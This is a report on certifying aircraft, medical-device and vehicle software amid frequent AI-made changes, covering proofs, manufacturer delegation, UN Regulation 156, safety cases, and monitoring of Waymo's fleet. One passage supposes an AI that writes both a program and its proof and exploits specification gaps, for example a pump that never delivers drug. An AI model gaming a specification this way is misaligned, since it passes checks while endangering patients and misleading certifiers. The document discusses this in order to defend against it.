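For software, proof can provide stronger evidence than simulation. Engineers write a requirement in a precise logical language, then prove that the program meets it for every possible input. A small, separate program checks each step of the proof. Testing can't match this coverage. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

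DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the DO-178C standard for airborne software, lets companies replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The company must show that its method never reports a property as proved when it might be false, and must justify every assumption behind the proof. It must also show that the proofs cover each requirement and, without test runs to reveal which code was used, look for code that serves no requirement. The company must still run some tests on the real flight computer, because a proof about the source code doesn't show that the hardware will run it correctly. On the A380, Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time.

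The main obstacle to proof has been the labor it requires. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which researchers proved correct in 2009. Proving its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Repeating even a fraction of that work after every update would be impractical for most manufacturers.

AI is quickly changing how programs are proved correct. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed to make proofs easy, 44 percent in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Most of the tasks were much smaller than a flight control program.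 These success rates are surely out of date, since AI systems have now written machine-checked proofs of major results in mathematics.

Of all the ways to replace testing, checked proofs cope best with a large number of changes. They don't need an error budget, because however many changes a company makes, no program with a checked proof can violate the proved property unless the checker has a flaw or one of the assumptions is false. A certifier doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since the checker works the same way whoever wrote it. When an AI tool changes the code, it can repair the proof at the same time, and the checker can often check the result in minutes.

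A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification is right. The infusion pump whose keypad made it easy to enter 50 instead of 5.0 could be proved to deliver exactly the rate the nurse entered. Boeing could have proved that MCAS moved the stabiliser whenever the one sensor it used reported a high angle of attack, and the aircraft would have been just as dangerous.

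The assumptions behind a proof can be wrong too. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that researchers had proved correct and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from mistakes in the specifications, the verification tools, and assumptions about the unproved software around the systems. None was in the part of the design that the proofs covered.

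An AI that writes both a program and its proof can exploit a gap in the specification, much as an optimiser exploits an error in a simulator. Suppose the specification for a drug pump requires only that the flow never exceed a set limit. A program that never delivers any drug satisfies it, and the proof is easy. An engineer would notice that program, but might miss one that stops the pump for ten seconds whenever the battery switches over. Adding a minimum flow to the specification rules out both programs, though other gaps may remain, as they may in a performance envelope.

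So the reviewer checks the specification instead of the code, which can save a lot of work. A specification might be 200 lines long for a 5,000-line program, and if an update changes only the program, the earlier review of the specification still holds. An update that adds a function needs new lines in the specification, and someone who understands how nurses or pilots will use the product has to review them.

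## Approving the manufacturer instead of each change

Simulation and proof make evidence easier to produce, but someone still has to examine it for each change. A certifier can avoid most of this work by examining the company instead. If the company has competent engineers and sound procedures, the certifier lets it judge many of its own changes and periodically checks how it does so.

### Company engineers who sign for the FAA

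Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which dates from 2005, a company sets up a unit of its own employees who make official findings on the agency's behalf. The FAA approves a manual that defines what the unit may do, and a team of FAA staff oversees the unit.

Suppose Boeing redesigns the bracket that holds a control actuator. A stress engineer calculates that the new bracket is strong enough and writes a report. A unit member, who also works for Boeing, checks the report against the strength rules and signs a finding that the design complies. Nobody at the FAA has to read the report unless the agency has kept that finding for itself.

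The FAA itself determines which version of the rules applies to a project, writes special conditions for features the existing rules don't cover, grants exemptions and issues the type certificate. It also chooses which findings to retain, and can delegate more of them as the project goes on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Some companies have more authority than Boeing has on a new model, because one kind of ODA allows its holder to issue supplemental type certificates itself.

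The FAA delegates because it has few engineers. Around the time of the MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress also told the FAA to fully delegate every function listed in a company's manual unless an inspection or investigation showed a need for limits.

Congress changed direction with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new unit member at companies that make large airliners, and FAA specialists advise those members. Supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work can face civil penalties. Before the FAA delegates a finding of compliance, it must also review any assumptions the finding relies on about how people will behave, such as how fast a pilot will react to a fault.

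The interference that worried Congress was real. House investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the unit members who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In February 2021 the inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements still didn't make unit members independent enough, and that FAA engineers struggled to do certification work and oversight at once. An expert panel set up under the 2020 act reported three years later that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

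These reviews show that the pressure existed and has probably eased. They don't estimate how often a unit member signs a finding that an FAA engineer would have refused, and a certifier would need that rate before delegating ten times as many findings.

### Design organisation approval in Europe

EASA approves the design organisation as a whole, and the company's engineers don't act for the agency. One engineer shows that a design complies, another checks the work independently, and the company signs a declaration of compliance. The approval lets the company classify its own design changes, approve the minor ones and, if EASA has agreed, approve certain kinds of major change. The approval has no expiry date, but EASA audits the company and can restrict or revoke the approval.

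EASA still decides on most major changes. Since 2019 it has set its level of involvement in each one by estimating how likely the company is to miss a failure to comply and how serious the result would be. It pays more attention to designs that are novel, complex or affect a critical function, and less when the company has a good record on similar work. This puts the agency's engineers where they are most useful, but it also makes today's scrutiny depend on a record the company built with earlier staff and tools.

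### Software updates for cars

In *UN Regulation 156*, Zastrow (2021) explained on behalf of Stellantis that carmakers want to add functions such as driver assistance to cars customers already own. A type approval covers the car as it left the factory, so regulators needed a way to keep the approval valid through years of updates. They chose to approve the carmaker's system for managing updates. According to VCA, Regulation 156 has applied in the EU since July 2026 to all new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send out updates affecting type-approved characteristics.

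*UN Regulation No. 156* (English text from Glama) requires two approvals. The first is a certificate for the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate for at most three years, but can check again at any time and withdraw it. The second is a type approval for the vehicle. The authority or its testing organisation tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe. If the certificate expires, existing type approvals remain valid.

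Suppose a carmaker wants to send out an update that makes its lane-keeping system steer more smoothly. Under the regulation, it has to:

1. Identify the other systems that interact with lane keeping, and the cars that should get the update.
2. Check that the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software in those cars.
3. Assess whether the update affects any type-approved system, such as the steering, or any parameter on which an approval depends.
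4. Assess whether it adds, alters or enables a function compared with the approved car, and whether the old test results still cover the car.
5. Assess whether it affects anything else the car needs to operate safely.
6. Verify and validate the update, and record its purpose, the systems it may affect and whether the company sought approval for it.
7. Inform the owner before installation of what will change and how long it will take.

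For updates sent wirelessly, the car must have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If driving during an update might be dangerous, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent that.

The regulation also ties software to approvals through a number called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for another UN regulation. Steering software, for example, falls under Regulation 79, so its number is the R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register that lists the software versions behind each number, along with checksums that show whether anyone has altered the code.

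The carmaker decides which updates the authority hears about, based on its answers to steps 3 and 4.

| What the carmaker concludes | What it does | RXSWIN |
|---|---|---|
| The update affects no approved system | Records the assessment and tests | Unchanged |
| It affects an approved system, but the approval and test results still cover the car | Records the assessment and tests | Unchanged |
| The approval no longer covers the car | Applies for an extension or a new approval | Changes |
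| The update management system itself has changed in a way that matters to the certificate | Informs the authority, which decides whether to check again | Not affected |

The first two rows resemble the FDA's letter to file, but the paper trail is stronger because the manufacturer has to keep records of every update in a form that an authority can inspect. However, since the RXSWIN changes only with the approval, fifty versions of the steering software could share one number. If the carmaker wrongly concludes that an update doesn't affect the steering approval, an inspector who reads the number will see nothing unusual.

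The authority learns more if the numbers aren't stored in the car, because the manufacturer must then declare its software versions to the authority and update the declaration each time they change. In September 2026 Japan proposed deleting this duty, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Japan's November draft kept the updated declarations and added a link between each software version and its RXSWIN. The declaration is worth keeping because, like Japan's notices for medical devices, it gives the certifier a running count of changes.

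### The 01 series and the disputes of 2026

The original regulation let carmakers choose whether to use software identification numbers (RXSWINs). In November 2025, the UN's World Forum for vehicle rules adopted a revision, the 01 series, by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs). The revision makes an RXSWIN mandatory for software updates after registration. According to GlobalAutoRegs' interpretation in *UN R156*, the manufacturer must assign one for every approval it assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system.

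Agreeing on the details has been harder. Most UN regulations were written for hardware, and an approval normally winds down when production ends, although cars may need updates for many years afterwards. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), a UN group proposes changing 13 regulations so that production doesn't count as finished while a manufacturer is still seeking extensions for updates. Manufacturers could also get a separate approval for the software in cars already on the road, and wouldn't have to repeat tests unnecessarily. In September 2026 the responsible working party postponed the amended text to its next session.

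OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubts that the numbers need their own provisions in every regulation. It warned in February 2026 that adding them could create circular references with Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In September it said that more than 100 regulations would need amending. Its concern about the workload is reasonable, but without these provisions some approvals have no formal link to the software they depend on. Japan has asked whether carmakers can send out any updates that affect an approval if the regulation concerned doesn't mention the numbers.

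The other dispute is over whether a carmaker should still be able to get its system certificate from one country's authority and its type approval from another's. Germany reported such a case in March 2026 and said the split had caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Together with France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK, it proposed that the same authority issue both. Industry groups objected, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026), that several authorities would then have to approve the same management system, and that nobody knew what would happen legally if someone challenged one of the certificates. The working party adopted an amended version in September, and governments are due to vote on it in March 2027.

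An authority that approves a car based on another country's audit has little basis of its own for trusting the carmaker's later decisions about updates, although the duplication that industry complains about is a real burden. Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see the manufacturer's register. Without that access, a second authority would struggle to find what the first one missed.

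Auditing also takes different skills from crash testing. In 2026 the UN began requiring testing organisations that audit management systems to meet ISO/IEC 17021, the international standard for such auditors (GlobalAutoRegs, *1958 Agreement*, 2026). The change reflects that UN regulations increasingly rely on audits of a company's processes.

### Quality systems and the Precertification pilot

Medical device regulators have audited companies for decades. A manufacturer needs a quality system, which is a set of procedures for designing, making, testing and changing its devices. In the EU, notified bodies audit this system at least once a year for most devices above the lowest risk class. In the US, FDA inspectors visit factories, and since February 2026 the agency's rules have been based on ISO 13485, the international standard that most other countries use. These audits usually supplement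 reviews of individual devices.

In 2017 the FDA tried to go further with its Software Precertification pilot. It proposed to assess software developers first, then give those with good records a shorter review of their products, or no review before sale for low-risk products. The FDA picked nine participants, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche, Samsung and the start-up Pear Therapeutics. It planned to judge companies on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture", and to follow their products' performance after release.

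The main obstacle was that US law requires the FDA to judge devices and gives it no power to clear a product because its maker is excellent. Three senators raised this problem in 2018. The agency therefore ran the pilot within the existing De Novo route, so each product still needed its own decision. In September 2022 the FDA reported that the approach wasn't practical under its current powers and that a new system would need legislation. It had also had too few products to test the idea on. Three months later Congress instead let the agency approve change control plans, which apply to one device at a time.

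The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether precertified companies make safer software, but it does show how quickly a company can change. Google bought Fitbit in 2021, while the pilot was still running, and Pear went bankrupt in 2023. A certificate based on a company's culture would have needed a new assessment after Fitbit's sale, and after Pear's bankruptcy someone else would have had to maintain the certified products.

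### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants and sold them in dozens of countries. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, audited its quality system from the late 1990s. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also examined the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier.

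For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone. TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. Former employees described clearing away the unapproved materials before the auditors arrived. The auditors read PIP's procedures and the related quality records, but they never examined its business records or had an implant tested. Invoices would have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

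French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory to follow up reports of ruptured implants and found the industrial silicone. They stopped sales, but by then around 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. The French government advised women to have them removed as a precaution. A court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

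The courts took longer to decide whether TÜV had done its job. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old device law gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read business records. They only had to act once they had evidence that a device might not comply. An auditor who doesn't look at invoices or products is unlikely to find such evidence. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV's liability, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found it negligent.

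The current EU device regulation closes this specific gap. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. For the highest-risk devices, their checks can include comparing the amount of material the company bought with the number of devices it finished. That comparison would very likely have exposed PIP. It wouldn't catch every substitution, but a manufacturer would find those quantities harder to fake than its own procedures.

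PIP was an unusually brazen fraud, so it is weak evidence of how often audited companies sell products that differ from the approved design. It is still relevant to honest companies because every audit and file review looked satisfactory while the product was wrong.

### Why the cost stays flat

The strongest argument for approving manufacturers is that the certifier's workload doesn't rise with the number of changes. Suppose certifying a carmaker takes an authority 100 working days every three years. That works out to about a day per update if the carmaker makes 30 updates a year, and about five minutes per update, with no extra staff, if it makes 3,000.

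Sampling remains somewhat effective at that scale. If 2 percent of a company's assessments are wrong and an auditor reads 50 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about 64 percent, whether there are 1,000 assessments or 100,000. Once auditors trace a mistake to a bad procedure, correcting the procedure improves every later assessment that uses it, whereas reviewing changes one at a time would fix only the change under review.

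But as with letters to file, the same error rate produces more mistakes as the number of changes grows, so the flat cost is a saving only if the procedure makes few enough errors at the higher volume.

Good procedures can also yield bad designs. An audit can confirm that a company reviewed each change, kept the records and trained its staff. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers asked the right question, as Boeing's unexamined assumption about pilots' reactions to MCAS shows. Past successes also give only limited assurance about the next project, as Littlewood and Strigini calculated.

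Boeing pays its unit members, and device makers choose and pay their notified bodies, which creates a conflict of interest. A notified body that is much stricter than its rivals, for example, risks losing customers. Certifiers can reduce this conflict by approving the individuals who do the assessments, punishing interference and making surprise visits, and both the 2020 act and the current EU device regulation move toward these measures. Regulators can't simply take the work back, because the people who best understand a new wing usually work for the company that designed it.

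### When AI does the designing

An organisation earns its approval with particular people, methods and results. If it then gives most of the design work to AI tools, should the approval carry over?

The case for carrying the approval over is that tests give the same results whoever designed the part, and a company's record-keeping doesn't get worse because a program did the design. Making the company start again would also discourage it from using tools that might produce safer designs.

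Approving the manufacturer is harder to justify when the approval rests on a track record. EASA looks at a company less closely if it has done similar work well, but that record reflects how well its staff caught the mistakes human engineers tend to make. An optimiser makes different mistakes, such as reducing a bracket's stiffness because nobody specified a minimum. Reviewers also have less time for each finding. If a unit member used to sign five a week and now has fifty, their past record is a weaker guide to how well they will review.

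EASA's system depends on a second engineer independently checking the first one's work. If the same AI model designs the part, writes the compliance report and drafts the reviewer's comments, both engineers' signatures may rest on the same reasoning, so the check would not be independent.

Existing rules already give certifiers a way to reconsider a manufacturer's approval. EASA must approve changes to a company's design system in advance if they are significant for showing compliance. Under Regulation 156, a carmaker must inform the authority of any change that affects the relevance of its certificate. Neither provision mentions AI, so a company could decide that it doesn't need to report a new AI design tool or get approval for it. Certifiers would do better to state explicitly that handing over design or compliance work to AI counts as a significant change.

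The approval could then carry over in part. The company would keep the privileges that depend on its records and version control. To earn back the right to judge AI-designed changes, it would have the certifier repeat a sample of its decisions. The FAA has done something similar with Boeing's finished aircraft. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and FAA inspectors issue them in alternating weeks, so the FAA can compare the results.

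Checking a sample of the manufacturer's decisions would take about two full-time engineers, compared with about 25 to review every change at 1,000 a month. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent would require checking at least 300 decisions, as with letters to file, which would take 1,200 hours at four hours each. The estimate of two engineers assumes that the check is repeated three times a year, each time the company adopts a new AI model. The sample would need to include physical parts as well as files, because AI tools can also write the files, and a complete and well-argued file can describe a part that nobody has tested.

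## Checking products after release

Repeating a sample of a manufacturer's decisions tests its judgement, and monitoring the product in use provides another check. Records from a car or pump can reveal a fault that the tests, reviewers and auditors missed. Continuous assurance, which means keeping the evidence for a product's safety current throughout its life, depends heavily on this monitoring.

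### Releasing in stages

Suppose a carmaker has new lane-keeping software for 100,000 cars. Instead of sending it to all of them at once, the company can work through a loop:

1. It sends the update to 1,000 cars.
2. Those cars report a few indicators, such as how often drivers grab the wheel and how close the car gets to the edge of the lane.
3. Engineers compare the results with those from cars still running the old version.
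4. If the new version does no worse, the company extends the release to 10,000 cars, then to the rest. If it does worse, the company fixes the update or withdraws it.
5. Engineers add the results to the evidence for the product's safety, and the next update starts from there.

The two groups need to drive during the same weeks, because a company that compared the new version in January with the old one in June might mistake the effects of ice for a software fault. It should also pick the first 1,000 cars at random, because owners who volunteer for early updates may drive differently. And it has to set the limits for each indicator beforehand, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

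Some companies add an earlier stage, often called shadow mode, in which the new version runs silently while the old one controls the car. Engineers look at the moments when the two disagree. This puts nobody at risk, but it can't show what would have happened next if the new version had been driving, because other drivers were reacting to the old one.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a broad claim divided into narrower ones, each backed by evidence. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

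UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, applies the idea to driverless cars and other autonomous products. It lists the subjects a safety case has to cover and calls for independent assessment, but sets no pass mark or minimum mileage. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

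Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars don't enter closed freeway lanes. A new release replaces the AI model that recognises cones and barriers.

| Narrower claim | Evidence before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a closure | 5,000 simulated closures, 400 on a test track, 20 million freeway miles | Engineers rerun the simulations and track tests, but the old miles no longer count in full |
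| The car steers around a closure it has recognised | Tests of the route-planning software | Still valid if the new model supplies the same data just as early |
| Remote staff can stop a car that enters a closure | Drills | Still valid |

After the reruns, the first claim rests mostly on closures that the company staged. Until the new model has driven enough miles of its own, the company could honestly make a narrower overall claim, that the cars stay out of closed lanes with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Delta certification uses the same reasoning, but a safety case makes it easier to see which claim has lost its support.

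Researchers have tried to put numbers on that loss. Denney and colleagues first proposed "dynamic" safety cases, in which data from the product in use updates the argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does this with a form of logic that splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a common formula, belief is the number of successes divided by the number of trials plus two, and disbelief is the number of failures divided by the same total. If the old model passed all 398 trials, belief is 398/400, or 99.5 percent, and uncertainty is 0.5 percent. If engineers count each old trial as a tenth of a trial after the release, belief falls to about 95 percent and uncertainty rises to about 5 percent. Engineers still have to choose that fraction by judging the affected area, as they would without the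 formula.

Averages like this also respond slowly to failures. One failure after 398 successes would lower belief only to 99.3 percent. The 2026 method therefore adds a rule that a recent breach of an early-warning indicator immediately refutes the claim.

For products that change constantly, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each version with the one before, having controls for rolling back updates, and keeping evidence that is dated and linked to earlier versions. A certifier should also ask for a comparison with the original, to prevent small declines between versions from adding up (bio-creep). *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes combining proofs made before release with monitoring afterwards. For example, a proof about a braking program might assume that sensor data never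 arrives more than 50 milliseconds late, and a monitor in the car can check whether that holds on real roads.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for vehicle rules adopted two matching texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The secretary of the working party behind them expected both to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The usual mutual recognition of approvals applies to Regulation 185 but not to the global text. Each country decides whether to adopt the global text, which the US, Canada and China supported. A country that decides it can't adopt it must notify the forum in writing, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous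 Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the US almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a draft that requires manufacturers to submit a safety case showing that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system that covers the product's whole life, which auditors check periodically. After release, they must monitor their cars, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what they learn to improve their hazard analysis.

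The drafts set no numerical limits on performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely on these requirements more than on strict pass/fail tests. That suits software that changes often, since no fixed set of tests could cover every road. It also means two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. In March 2027 the forum is due to adopt a guide to interpreting the rules.

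The rules are still vague about how monitoring should affect an approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to spell out how a finding leads to corrective action and a review of the approval, and to add early-warning indicators and a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. The drafting group's list for its second phase includes software updates and driving systems that consist of a single AI model. Its proposals are due by January 2029. By then, a car updated monthly from January 2027 would be on about its 25th version.

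The company that operates a robotaxi may not be the one that built it, so the two may both have a role in monitoring it. *Safety Monitoring Framework*, from the British transport research company TRL, recommends that authorities assess a vehicle's monitoring capability at type approval. The operator would then set out its own monitoring duties in a separate safety case for the deployment.

The US has no federal approval of cars that regulators could review after release, but carmakers must report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew this requirement for three years in a simpler form focused on safety-critical information.

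### How much evidence one version produces

Suppose a fleet runs for 10 million hours a year and has one dangerous failure per million hours, so the company sees about 10 failures a year. If a bad update doubles the rate and stays in use for a year, the company sees about 20. If it raises the alarm at 16, it would catch the doubling 84 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a normal year.

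If the company releases a new version every month, each version runs for about 833,000 hours and has 0.8 failures on average. If the failure rate doubles, the average rises to 1.7. To keep false alarms to about 5 percent, the company can raise an alarm only after three failures in a month, and it would then miss a doubled rate more than three times in four. Over 12 harmless releases, it would still have a 47 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Releasing every three months would raise the chance of catching a doubled rate only to about 38 percent.

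A staged release produces even less evidence. If 5 percent of the fleet gets the update for the first month, the new version runs for about 42,000 hours. If nothing fails, the 3/p rule shows only that the failure rate is below 72 per million hours, which is 72 times the old rate. The stage is still worthwhile because an update that failed once every 1,000 hours would fail about 40 times during it, and 95 percent of users would never receive that update. However, an update that makes a product only twice as dangerous will usually go undetected.

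### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes unusually detailed safety figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Serious injuries were 95 percent less common. These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

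Waymo did this analysis itself, and its figure for human drivers includes an upward correction for injury crashes not reported to the police. But Waymo must report its own crashes and the reports are public, so outsiders can check its count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and reached the same main finding in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

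Those miles are less clear evidence about the software now on the road. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. He cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles.

A running total hides recent changes. Waymo (2026) had counted more than 220 million miles by the end of March, and its cars drove about 51 million more in the next three months, less than a fifth of the total through June. If the injury crash rate had doubled in those three months, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82 percent to about 79 percent.

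Looking at each version separately avoids this problem but leaves less data. If Waymo released new driving software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected in 17 million miles | What a month on one version could show |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 11 at Waymo's average rate | It would catch a doubling about 87 percent of the time |
| Serious injury or death | 0.2 at Waymo's average rate | With no such crashes, the version is probably safer than human drivers, but it could be much worse than the previous version |
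| Death | 0.2 at the average US rate | Very little, since matching the human rate takes about 16 months without a death |

Waymo now has a large enough fleet to judge a software version by its own injury record, which few companies could do. But the 87 percent is a best case. Of the roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. If most of those were other drivers running into a Waymo, a software fault would have little effect on their number. A fault that doubled only the other crashes would go unnoticed more than half the time.

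Miles driven with earlier versions are still useful evidence about the parts of the car that haven't changed, but they can't rule out a new fault in the latest version.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses a benchmark that leaves out freeways. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026, after incidents in construction zones, it paused freeway trips nationwide and took corrective action. The following month it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. It gradually resumed freeway trips from late July.

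On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. On 20 November, it announced two recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026) covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police used hand signals. At the end of the month, one of the recalls still had no fix.

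In the US, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect. The repair can be a software update, so the car may never visit a workshop. Waymo's recalls cover the whole fleet because the cars share the same software, and therefore its faults. If three cars fail at the same road closure, that probably counts as one failure repeated three times. The 3/p rule gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below p. It assumes that failures are independent, so it can make a large fleet's record look more informative than it is.

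Waymo said that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have shown up in its injury crash rate. Miles driven are also a poor measure of whether the summer's fix worked, since most miles contain no closures. Counting how many closures the cars met and how many they entered would be more useful. By the 3/p rule, meeting a thousand closures without entering any would put the share they enter below 0.3 percent.

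### Warning signs short of a crash

Because crashes are rare, companies and certifiers look for more common events that tend to precede them. If the fleet in the earlier example had 100 near misses for every dangerous failure, each monthly version would produce about 83 near misses, and a doubling of that rate would be obvious within a couple of weeks.

Monitoring near misses works only if they rise and fall with real failures. The European Commission tested two possible indicators on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash 88 percent of the time, and the time left before a collision at current speeds did so 83 percent of the time.

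Those are good scores, but cars are expected to be close together just before they collide. A certifier would also want evidence that fleets that follow other cars more closely later have more crashes. Neither indicator would flag a robotaxi driving alone into a closed lane. Someone has to think of each kind of failure before choosing an indicator for it, just as they do before setting pass marks in a change control plan.

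### Medical devices in use

A medical device often cannot detect its own mistakes. A program that flags strokes on brain scans gets no signal that it missed one unless a hospital compares its results with the final diagnoses. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that encouraged makers of AI devices to plan for monitoring performance after release. That September, without creating new duties, it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline and what should trigger a new assessment.

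In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO for digital devices that help manage chronic conditions. Selected manufacturers can offer a device without the usual authorisation while they collect data on patient outcomes and share it with the agency. This goes further than a change control plan, because monitoring partly replaces the first review.

The amount of data again limits what monitoring can find. Suppose the stroke program normally finds 90 percent of strokes, but a retrained version finds only 80 percent at one hospital. If the hospital checked 100 confirmed strokes and raised an alarm at 16 misses, it would catch the decline 87 percent of the time. Collecting 100 strokes takes 50 days at two a day, but nearly two years at one a week. By then, a company that retrained the model every month would have replaced it more than 20 times. Pooling data from several hospitals is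 faster, but the average can hide a serious decline at one of them, and AI models often perform worse at new hospitals.

### Taking a change back

Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody can act on what it finds. A robotaxi company can return its whole fleet to the previous software, perhaps overnight, which limits how long a faulty version can do damage. This isn't always safe, since reversing a security patch restores the vulnerability it fixed.

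Aircraft software takes more work to reverse. In November 2025 Airbus warned airlines that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. On most of them, technicians could reinstall an earlier software version in a few hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware and stayed on the ground longer. Replacing a cracked structural part is harder still, and the usual first response is to order repeated inspections until airlines can repair it.

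Implants are the hardest products to take back. Removing a heart wire such as the Sprint Fidelis can tear a vein or the heart, so for many patients it was safer to keep a wire that might fracture. Slow failures also leave more patients with a faulty implant. If surgeons implant 10,000 artificial hips of one design a year and the hips start to loosen after five years, about 50,000 patients have one before the first clear warning.

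Hardware makers can still release in stages, but each stage takes years. A voluntary British scheme called Beyond Compliance, set up after the failures of metal-on-metal hips, introduces new joint implants gradually while independent experts review the results. This is sensible for one new hip every few years, but it would not work for a company whose AI tools produced a better hip every month. No version would be used in enough patients for long enough for the experts to judge it.

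Monitoring can replace some testing before release for products that a company can watch closely and whose changes it can quickly undo. Self-driving software meets both conditions better than almost any other product in the three industries, so it is a poor guide to brackets and heart valves.

### Are users the test subjects?

Critics object that this approach moves testing from the laboratory to the public. To some extent that is unavoidable. A fault that affects one patient in 50,000 will almost never appear in a trial of 1,000, so the first people to use any new product bear some of the risk from faults that trials miss.

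Regulators generally accept that risk if the company meets certain conditions. It must first show that the product is reasonably safe, as the UN rules require, so that monitoring is used to find the remaining risks. It must also report problems to an authority that can stop the product, as California did within a week of the Burlingame incident. Patients normally have to give informed consent to join a trial of an unapproved device, but buyers of an approved one don't, because the certifier has already judged that its benefits outweigh its risks.

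Pedestrians don't consent to the risks of robotaxis, so the best argument for exposing them is that they are safer as a result. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 that it would expect from human drivers. Reimer thinks that robotaxis will need to be far safer than human drivers to expand, and that companies would earn more trust by being open about their limitations.

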